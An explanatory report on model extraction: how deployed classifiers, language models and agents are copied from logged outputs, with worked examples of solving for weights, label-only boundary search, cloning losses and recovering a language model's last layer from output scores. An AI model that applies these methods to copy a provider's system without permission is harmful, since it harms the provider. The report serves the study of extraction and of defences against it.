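# Copying a deployed AI agent from its behaviour: how it is done, what it puts at risk and which defences work

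## What it means to copy an agent from its behaviour

Copying an AI agent from its behaviour means training a second system on a record of what the first one did, until the second acts much as the first would. The copier needs only a log of inputs and outputs, not the original's code or its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Anyone who can use the system, or watch others use it, can keep such a log. Researchers first copied online prediction services this way, and later language models and agents. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that three US security agencies issued a joint warning about such copying that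 September.

Suppose a company pays for a coding agent and asks it to make an old program work with a new release of a library. This job is the running example in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent runs the tests and traces the failure to a function that the new release has dropped. It swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, undoes the change, writes a small local wrapper instead, and reruns all the tests, which pass. The company gets a working program and, on many services, a log of the agent's work. OpenAI's Codex, for example, shows users terminal logs and test outputs (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From Service Access to Capability Theft*). If the company keeps every command in that log, adds the logs of several hundred other jobs, and trains a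 cheaper model to issue the same commands in the same circumstances, that model is a copy of the paid agent.

### Agents, policies and trajectories

In this report, an agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, through tools, software or a body, and observes the results. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a controller that steers a car. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines agents built on language models more narrowly, as systems that perceive an environment, keep track of its state over several turns, plan towards a goal, and change things by calling tools or messaging other agents. A language model on its own takes one input, returns one output and keeps no memory of the exchange.

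The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) defines it as the mapping from the task and all earlier actions and observations to the next action. In a language-model agent, this rule depends on both the model and the harness, the software that runs the loop, calls the tools and selects what the model reads. It often also depends on stored memories and skill files (written instructions for one kind of task). Luo and colleagues treat the policy as the joint product of all these parts, and cite earlier work in which behaviour changed substantially with the harness while the model stayed the same. This is a problem for a copier, who records the behaviour of the whole system but usually trains only a model.

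A trajectory is the record of one run. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) represents it as a system message (the operator's standing instructions), a task description, and then alternating actions and observations until the run ends. Someone copying the agent from outside normally lacks the system message and must work from the rest.

To collect trajectories on tasks of their own choosing, copiers need query access, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as the ability to send queries to a trained model and get its predictions or generated output back. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is legitimate in itself. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation,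 done inside a company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, which is done without permission and often breaks the provider's terms of use. An authorised distiller may also be able to train on the original's internal activations, while an adversarial one typically has only the outputs. In security, an "extraction attack" means using queries without permission to build a copy of a model or recover its parameters.

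### The cloning objective

Behavioural cloning is the plainest way to turn trajectories into a copy. It treats every recorded step as a worked example: here is what the original had seen, here is what it did next, now predict that. Write $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$ (the task plus all earlier actions and observations) and $a_t$ for the action the original took. Training adjusts the copy's weights to minimise

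$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_{\text{copy}}(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\pi_{\text{copy}}(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the copy gives to the recorded action. If the copy was certain of that action the step adds nothing to the sum, and if it thought the action unlikely the step adds a lot. Here are three invented steps from the library job, using natural logarithms.

| Recorded action | Probability before training | Loss before | Probability after training | Loss after |
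|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test suite | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Open the file named in the error | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Write a wrapper for the missing function | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Sum | | 3.219 | | 0.667 |

Most of the starting loss comes from the wrapper, to which the untrained copy gave only a 10% chance, so training acts most strongly on that action. The summed losses correspond to the copy's chance of reproducing all three actions, given the recorded history at each step. That chance rises from 4% before training (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1) to 51% afterwards. The copy never has to predict the test suite's output, because observations enter only as part of the history. In a language-model agent, each action is a string of tokens, the word fragments the model reads and writes, and the log-probability of a command is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

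The formula does not measure whether the tests pass. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes this as a basic limitation of cloning, because the method imitates strings of tokens, whereas a trajectory is a chain of decisions that each depend on the current state. The histories in the sum also all come from the original's own runs, so a copy that makes an early mistake can reach situations the record does not cover, and this problem gets worse in longer runs. Luo and colleagues warn that training only on clean successes removes diagnosis and recovery from the data. If the copier deletes the bad patch and its reversal from the library job, for example, that run no longer shows the copy how to back out of a mistake.

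### Four things a copier may want

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts copiers by their goals. The scheme was designed for classifiers, but it also applies to agents with some adjustment.

A copier's most ambitious goal is to recover the exact parameters, but outputs alone cannot determine them. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If you double every weight and the bias going into one such unit and halve the weights coming out, the parameters change but the outputs stay exactly the same, so no query can distinguish the two versions. Jagielski and colleagues therefore call exact extraction a strawman. A copier can at best find one of the networks that behave identically to the original. Partial recovery is possible, however. NIST's taxonomy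 of attacks (2025) cites work that recovered one layer of commercial language models, up to symmetries of this sort.

A copier may settle for matching the original's outputs, but matching them on every possible input is still very hard in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so a copier can discover the other outputs only by happening to query that fraction. With 8-bit inputs and a layer 30 units wide, their bound is around 10^24 queries. Real models are not designed to be this hard to copy, but the result means that agreement on a large number of queries cannot rule out odd behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. In practice, copiers measure fidelity, the share of inputs of some chosen kind on which the copy and the original agree. *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a finer measure for policies,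 the distance between the probabilities that the two systems give to each possible action.

Most commercial copiers presumably care about task success rather than fidelity to the original. Lyu and colleagues define an agent's capability as its expected success rate over a family of tasks, with a checker that marks each run as passed or failed. Jagielski and colleagues rank the equivalent goal for classifiers as the easiest of those they consider, because the copy need not reproduce the original's mistakes. A copy can score differently on the two measures. If the original gets 90 of 100 cases right, a copy with perfect fidelity also gets 90, while a copy that gets all 100 right can agree with the original on at most 90. The gap can be wider for agents, because two agents may solve the same problem with different but equally valid sequences of tool calls. In that case, low agreement on individual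 actions is not evidence that the copying failed.

Finally, an attacker may use the copy as a stand-in for studying the original. An attacker who has the copy's weights can search it for adversarial examples (inputs altered so that the model makes a mistake) and then try them on the real system, or use the copy to work out whether a given person's data was in the original's training set. Jagielski and colleagues call this reconnaissance. It needs fidelity, because the copy is useful only if it fails where the original fails. According to NIST, extraction is often a step towards other attacks of this kind.

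### What copying is not

Weight theft means taking the file containing the model's weights, by breaking into the provider's machines or with help from an insider. The thief gets the exact model and doesn't need to train anything. Account bans and query limits don't prevent this kind of theft, and locking down the servers doesn't stop a customer from saving logs.

Training data extraction tries to make a model repeat passages it memorised during training. This sometimes works on language models, and NIST mentions email addresses being extracted at rates above 8% for certain models. The attack harms the people whose data is exposed, but it does not give the attacker a working agent.

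Prompt extraction targets the operator's hidden instructions. It can be easy. In work that NIST cites, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Skill files are open to similar attacks. But an agent's ability also depends on the system that carries out the instructions, and Lyu and colleagues stress that the same skill file does not give two agents the same ability.

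The literature's terminology is confusing on this point. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups copying a model's function, recovering its training data and stealing its prompts under "model extraction". A defence that works against one of these may be useless against the others, so it helps to check which of them a paper tested.

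### What the copier gets to see

The least informative records show only the agent's actions, such as a game player's moves or the commands in a terminal log, without its reasons for choosing them. Final answers usually rank next, though for agents that order is debatable. *Daydreaming* (2026) considers a paying customer who receives only the agent's closing message and any files it returns. That customer sees the result but has to guess the steps that led to it, which may well be worse for copying than having only the commands.

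Confidence scores also show which other outputs the original came close to choosing. A classifier that returns "cat, 55%; fox, 40%" gives the copier more information than one that returns only "cat", so Jagielski and colleagues grade access from the top label alone up to the raw scores for every class. For a language model, the equivalent is the probability of each possible next token. Cloning does not need these numbers, but with them a copier can match the original's whole distribution and not just the option it picked.

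Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act. According to Kopiczko and colleagues, closed providers such as OpenAI return that text encrypted, with at most a readable summary. Full reasoning traces, the most detailed view on this scale, come mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But in the same experiments with an open-weight original, copies trained on short summaries had higher average task success than copies trained on the full reasoning.

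Who picks the tasks matters, as well as how much each record shows. A passive observer is limited to trajectories that already exist, although many are public. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws 345,667 of them from 21 benchmarks that publish complete runs. Someone with query access can choose tasks where the copy is weak, or let the copy act and ask the original to correct it, which a fixed archive doesn't allow. Querying costs money and risks detection, because queries go through an account and leave a pattern, while a provider may never learn that someone has downloaded a public archive.

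### More to learn from, and more to get wrong

An agent makes dozens of decisions in a single task, each a whole command or block of code, whereas one query to an image classifier yields a single label, which carries at most ten bits of information even with a thousand classes. When Kopiczko and colleagues ran an open-weight model once on each of 250 software repair tasks, they collected 8,993 turns, about 36 per task. These turns also show what a finished answer does not, such as which checks the agent runs, how it interprets error messages and when it gives up on an approach. Lyu and colleagues argue that this information is the valuable part, because written skill files often omit it.

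The same features make an agent harder to copy. An agent's wrong move changes what it sees next, whereas a classifier's wrong label doesn't affect its later inputs. Part of the agent's behaviour depends on a harness, memory and tools that the copier may not have. The log can also be incomplete, because some commands change things in the environment that no later output shows. A copy that agrees with the original on most steps may still fail the task if it errs on a crucial one, such as undoing the bad patch.

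So a collection of trajectories is not in itself a working copy, and whether it becomes one has to be settled case by case. In each case, we need to establish first what passes to the copy, and then what stops the copying without burdening honest customers more than they will accept. The Frontier Model Forum worries that capabilities will pass to the copy and safety measures will not, and Anthropic expects the same of illicitly distilled models. Both forecasts come from parties with a stake in the matter, and experiments can test them. Honest customers also read the agent's logs, to check what it did on their behalf, and the Forum concedes that every collection method on its list also has benign uses.

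## Classifiers copied through prediction services

The first commercial systems that researchers copied from their outputs were classifiers, models that take in the details of a case and return a category. By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the specialist firm BigML all let customers upload data, train a classifier on the firm's servers and query it over the internet. Google and BigML also let a classifier's owner charge other people for queries, which makes money only as long as paying is cheaper than building a copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested whether paying was cheaper in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They attacked models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's.

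| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit risk | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 |

All four copies matched the original on every input tested. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction, so the digit classifier cost seven cents to copy.

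### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is simple enough to copy with school algebra. The model multiplies each of its $d$ input features by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$ (the bias), and turns the sum into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Rearranged, the formula reads

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b.$$

The copier chose the input $x$ and received $p$ as the confidence score, so the only unknowns are the $d$ weights and the bias. Each query supplies one linear equation, and $d+1$ independent equations determine everything. With two features, three queries are enough:

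| Input | Confidence | Log-odds, log(p/(1−p)) | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 | w₂ = −2 |

The copier can now work out the original's answer at (1, 1) without asking for it. The log-odds there are 1 − 2 = −1, which means a confidence of 0.269.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to copy their two-category test models. The number of queries depends on how many features the model has, not on how much data it was trained on. This is a problem for a service that hopes to recover large training costs through small fees per query.

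To copy a neural network, which doesn't give linear equations, the copier can search for parameters that reproduce the recorded confidences. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries (five per parameter) produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. Decision trees need a different method. A tree sorts each case through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. Each leaf has a confidence score that is often unique, so the score can identify the leaf. The copier changes one feature at a time and notes where the score changes, which reveals the questions.

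An attacker with a copy can also carry out other attacks with fewer queries to the original model. An earlier attack had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's training set by querying the model thousands of times per person. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model first, ran the reconstruction on their copy, and recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries.

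### Labels only, and rounded scores

Returning the category and withholding the confidence, the obvious countermeasure, doesn't stop a copier from reproducing the labels. In the two-feature example, the copier would learn that (1, 0) is a "yes" and (0, 1) is a "no", which shows only that w₁ + b is positive and w₂ + b is negative. But the label must flip somewhere on the line between those points. The copier can query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the flip, and repeat. Ten queries locate the flip to within about a thousandth of the line's length, close to (2/3, 1/3), where the log-odds are zero. Enough of these points determine the boundary between "yes" and "no". They can't determine the size of the weights, since (1, −2) and (10, −20) produce the same labels everywhere, but a copier who only wants labels doesn't need to know it.

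Lowd and Meek had published a search of this kind for linear classifiers in 2005. On the 2016 test models it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations took. Tramèr and colleagues also tried training a rough copy, querying the original where the copy was least certain, and retraining. This reached 99% agreement on the linear models with 827 queries. For logistic regression with more than two categories, having only labels raised the number of queries about a hundredfold, to 26,000 on average. For small neural networks, the copy still disagreed with the original on almost 1% of test cases after 108,200 queries per model, and Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether making it more accurate would be cheaper than paying for predictions. Withholding scores can therefore make copying unprofitable in some cases, but it doesn't prevent it.

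Rounding the scores is a weaker version of the same defence. If the service reports 0.73 instead of 0.731, the copier knows only that the true value lies between 0.725 and 0.735, and the log-odds between about 0.97 and 1.02. This gives the copier a narrow range instead of an exact equation, and further queries can narrow it more. A bare label would reveal only that the log-odds were above zero. In the tests, rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to protect logistic regression (BigML already rounded to five). Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. Some decision trees were better protected, because rounding gave different leaves the same score and the copier could no longer use scores to tell those leaves apart.

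Both defences make the service less useful to honest customers. For example, a bank needs to know which loan predictions are uncertain if it sends those applications to a human reviewer.

### Copying with the wrong pictures

The models in these attacks were tiny. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the 2016 approach on full-sized image classifiers, but the copies did no better than chance. The researchers then trained a new network on the original's answers instead of trying to recover its parameters. Their attacker has none of the original's training images and doesn't know its architecture or even what its categories mean.

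They trained four original classifiers and sent each one 60,000 photographs picked at random from ImageNet, a public collection of mostly everyday images. They then trained a copy of each original to reproduce the probabilities it returned, and tested the copy on the original's test set.

| Original's task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% | 0.96 |
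| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 0.89 |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 0.89 |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 0.82 |

The bird result is the most surprising, because only about 1% of the species were among ImageNet's categories. Most of the images sent to the bird classifier didn't show birds, so its answers were wrong as descriptions. But they presumably still showed which shapes and textures the original responds to, and the copy could learn to respond in the same way. Orekondy and colleagues also report making a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service for as little as $30.

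Each copy, though, began as a network already trained on ImageNet, so it could recognise a great deal before the first query. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) tested the attack independently and pointed out that it also relies on the service returning its full list of probabilities. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), that test found that the attack worked well provided both the original and the copy had started from pre-trained networks. Copiers without suitable pictures can generate their own, but according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), attacks that do so need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands.

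So some of what looks like stolen ability was freely available beforehand. The same may be true when someone copies an agent by retraining a capable open-weight model. A fair test has to compare the copy with both the original and the model it started from.

### Accurate copies and faithful copies

Jagielski and colleagues ran a comparison of that kind on a much larger target, an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They used the original to label the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and trained two copies on the results. The better copy had the right category among its top five guesses 94.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own free labels and 97.2% for the original. Access to the original helped, but with 1.3 million queries the copy gained only a small part of the advantage that the original had from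 its billion private pictures.

A copier can use MixMatch to reduce the number of queries it needs. With this method, the copy predicts labels for pictures that were never sent to the original, then trains on those predictions as well as the original's answers. With 250 queries, a copy of a house-number classifier reached 95.8% accuracy, against 97.4% for the original. Ordinary training on 4,000 queries reached only 94.3%. A cap on queries would have to be very tight to stop this, and detectors that look for suspicious query patterns also miss it, because the copier picks the pictures without reacting to earlier answers. But the copier did need tens of thousands of unlabelled pictures of the right kind, which in the experiment were the original's own training images with the labels removed.

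Even highly accurate copies did not match the original on every input. Jagielski and colleagues tested how faithful a trained copy can be by using the original's training images (small pictures of clothing), architecture and training settings. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random choices made during training, which left tiny irregularities in the graphics chips as the only source of randomness, raised this to just 93.7%. On inputs of pure noise, agreement without the fixed choices was 60.2%. Chance in the training process determines the answers that the training data leaves open, so two copies made from identical records will differ from each other as well as from the original.

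*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the highest fidelity achieved by a copier with complete access to the training data and settings. That figure is better read as a result for one set of clothing pictures, because in the same 2019 paper a copy of the house-number classifier reached 97.6% fidelity with 4,000 queries. The noise result probably matters more for agents, which can end up in situations that no record covers. Two copies that look equally good on recorded tasks may behave quite differently in those situations.

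### Recovering the network itself

A copier who needs near-perfect fidelity has to go back to solving for the parameters. Jagielski and colleagues found a way to do this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off.

Suppose one unit contributes 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ − 1) to the output. As the copier increases x₁ from (0, 0), the slope changes by 6 at x₁ = 0.5, where the unit switches on. Varying x₂ around that point, the copier finds a slope change of 12, so the weight on x₂ is twice the size of the weight on x₁. A few more queries reveal that it has the opposite sign. The point where the slope changes then gives the bias. The only thing left unknown is how the scale is divided between the incoming and outgoing weights, which doesn't affect the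 outputs. After repeating this for every unit, the copier can solve for the last layer with linear algebra.

The attack worked almost perfectly on small digit classifiers. About 150,000 queries recovered a 12,500-parameter network that agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, the attack took about 1.2 million queries and the copy disagreed on two images. But the attack requires the network's raw outputs at very high precision, so withholding or blurring them defeats it. Extra layers also make the attack harder, because kinks from different layers get mixed together, the copier controls the inputs of deeper units only indirectly, and small errors in the first layer grow in each layer after it.

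Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov attacked deeper networks in 2020 by treating extraction as codebreaking, with the parameters as the secret key. Their attack still assumed access to exact raw outputs, according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Cryptographers have since tried to extract networks from labels alone. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first such attack that could in theory produce an equivalent network, and reported that extracting a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on a single processor core. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) then described a method whose running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially.

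The 2025 paper argues that this does not always hold. Some units are on for practically every input, so the copier almost never sees them switch. A single such unit can block the attack, and seeing it switch gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper's workaround recovers the missing parameters from later layers, which reduces the number of queries.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026) most clearly shows current progress. It carries out every step of a label-only attack on trained deep networks, which earlier work had not managed. The copies agree with the originals on more than 98% of labels. The networks classify digits or clothing and have four or six hidden layers, each only 16 units wide. If the input images are the usual 28 × 28 pixels, each network has roughly 14,000 parameters.

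Other researchers are relaxing the remaining assumptions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the attacks to a different kind of unit, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with image networks whose layout the copier doesn't know. Few defences are designed specifically against these attacks. Kurian and Aysu presented Train to Defend, which they called the first, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026) broke it.

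A language model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 70,000 times larger than the networks in the September result and has a different internal structure. Zhao and colleagues judged in 2025 that complete recovery remained impractical at that scale, and none of the newer attacks comes close to that size. Anyone copying a large model through its public interface has to train on its answers and accept an imperfect copy.

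## Language models copied through text interfaces

Researchers have changed their minds more than once about how much a language model's answers help someone copy it. The first experiments suggested that an attacker could copy a model using only its replies to nonsense queries.

### Nonsense questions

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied models built on BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large body of text and released for free. Developers specialised BERT in a single task with a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for four tasks, treated the resulting models as commercial services, and fine-tuned a second BERT on their answers.

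The copier had none of the services' training data. Some queries were random words, including questions such as "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" Others used real Wikipedia passages, with questions made of random words from the passage.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
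| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage (F1) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |

F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The yes-or-no copy is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516, that copy reached 72.7%.

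Withholding the confidence scores made almost no difference here, although the 2016 attacks had needed far more queries without them. The sentiment copy trained on Wikipedia text scored 91.3% using only the labels and 91.4% using the full probabilities.

Nonsense queries worked because the copier started from BERT, which had already learned a lot of English in pre-training, so the copy mostly needed to learn the task from the queries. Krishna and colleagues also tried a small network without pre-training. It scored 79.5 when trained on real questions labelled by the original, but only 58.9 when trained on the Wikipedia queries. Starting from XLNet, a stronger free model, raised the passage-reading copy's score from 86.1 to 89.2.

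The copies also matched the originals less closely than their accuracy suggests. The passage-reading copy's answers overlapped with the original's at 86.6 F1 on real questions, but at only 59.2 on new nonsense queries like those it was trained on. This is partly because nonsense queries have no settled answer. Five originals that differed only in the random choices made during training agreed with each other at 53.0 F1 on such queries.

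### Translation services

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained networks to imitate the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection to these services and trained a new network on each one's German output. They estimated that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10.

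They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. On news text, Google scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5; Bing scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4; and Systran scored 27.8 and its copy 27.6. On transcripts of talks, which the copier had not collected, the copies stayed within 0.9 points of the originals. On Nepali-to-English translation, where good training data is scarce, Google scored 22.1, its copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1.

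These copies learned to translate from the copied model's outputs. They did not begin as pre-trained language models, so they lacked the head start that explains much of Krishna's result. But translation between two languages is one narrow task, and the copier had millions of examples.

Wallace and colleagues then searched the copies for small changes to a sentence that would also fool the real service. For example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C. When they tried to flip a chosen word to its opposite, between 12% and 23% of the changes that fooled a copy also fooled the service it came from.

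Some of these attacks would have worked without any copying, because translation systems share weaknesses. To measure this effect, the researchers built the same kind of attack on a model trained on human translations. With garbled inputs that translate into threats or abuse, 8.8% of the attacks built on that model worked on Google's system, compared with 17.5% of those built on the copy, so copying roughly doubled the success rate.

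### Style without ability

By 2023, developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it at everything. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such copying worked.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes copies of ChatGPT trained on data collected without querying OpenAI. The researchers took about 50,000 examples from a site where users had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and tens of thousands more from a research dataset and public chat channels. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this material. Crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as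 equal or better.

However, on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies were no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. They had learned only how ChatGPT writes. The last column below compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so it shows about the best a copy could do.

| Measure of style | LLaMA before copying | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
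|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

One copy answered a question about machine learning with a neat overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily mistake such an answer for a competent one.

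In a second experiment in the same paper, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on the Natural Questions benchmark, and trained LLaMA on those instead. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 on the benchmark before any copying, 15 after training on the much larger set of broad conversations, and 27 after training on the targeted questions. The targeted questions closed most of the gap with ChatGPT, which scored 31.

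The researchers' explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. A copy trained on confident answers to questions it can't answer may learn to guess confidently. They concluded that a larger base model was a better use of resources than more imitation data. They also listed limits to their test, including that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and only direct imitation of the outputs.

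### Worked reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The accompanying report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes fine-tuning smaller open models on R1's worked solutions, a case of authorised distillation.

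A later review, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), collected scores on AIME, a hard American school maths competition, and MATH-500, a set of somewhat easier problems. The table also includes scores for DeepSeek's much larger chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the company's own report.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the original | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Copy with 14 billion parameters | 69.7% | 93.9% |
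| Copy with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Copy with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 90.2% |
| Oat-Zero-7B: same starting model as the 7-billion copy, reinforcement learning only | 43.3% | 80.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter copy beat DeepSeek-V3 on both tests, which is hard to explain as imitation of style. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that copies with 32 and 70 billion parameters also outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and maths tasks. It also reports that copying improved small models more than running R1's reinforcement learning on them.

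Other groups then improved the copies through reinforcement learning, without using R1 any further. They raised the 7-billion-parameter copy's score on AIME from 55.5% to 69.8% and the smallest copy's from 28.9% to 43.1%. If an outsider had made such a copy without permission, closing their account afterwards would not have prevented these improvements.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. DeepSeek's set held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, nearly 30 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. It was also much cleaner. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek sampled several solutions from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones, whereas nobody had checked the ChatGPT conversations this way.

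How well the training examples cover the tested task probably matters more than how many there are. Three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or code, the subjects in which the copies did so well. In Gudibande's targeted experiment and Wallace's translation work, the copier also trained on many examples of the task it later tested. The shared ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, ranged over many subjects but covered no benchmark well.

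The examples also differed in content. A typical mathematics example in DeepSeek's set was about 6,100 tokens long and included the attempts, checks and corrections that led to the answer. Cloning trains the copy on all of these steps. Solving a mathematics problem is mostly a matter of carrying out such steps, so a copy that has learned to check its work can also do so on new problems. But someone who doesn't know who sang a particular song can't work out the answer. An agent's log is closer to the mathematics examples because it also records the steps.

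A copy's performance also depends on its starting model. DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter copies began as Qwen models that already specialised in mathematics. Oat-Zero-7B started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and reached 43.3% on AIME without seeing any R1 solutions. Much of the copy's ability must therefore have been attainable without copying, which fits Gudibande's view that fine-tuning brings out what a model already has.

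None of these experiments varied the factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Gudibande and colleagues were right that a copier can't cheaply acquire broad factual knowledge from conversations, and the mathematics scores don't contradict that. But their paper's title overstates the case, because a copier with a strong base model and plenty of correct worked examples can gain real ability in the subjects those examples cover.

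### One layer from the output scores

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted parameters instead of copying behaviour. They recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

Before picking the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. There are far more scores than hidden numbers. One version of Meta's LLaMA turns 4,096 hidden numbers into 32,000 scores. The scores therefore can't vary independently, and the pattern in them reveals how many hidden numbers there are.

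Take a toy model with two hidden numbers and four tokens, whose last layer is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Prompt | Hidden state (the copier can't see it) | Scores (the copier can see them) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| C | (3, −1) | (3, −1, 2, 4) |

The copier can check from the scores alone that C is twice A minus B. Every further response will also be a linear combination of A and B. The responses therefore have rank 2, meaning that only two of them are independent, and this rank is the width of the hidden state. The matrix with A and B as its columns equals $W$ multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, so the copier also has the last layer, up to that unknown matrix.

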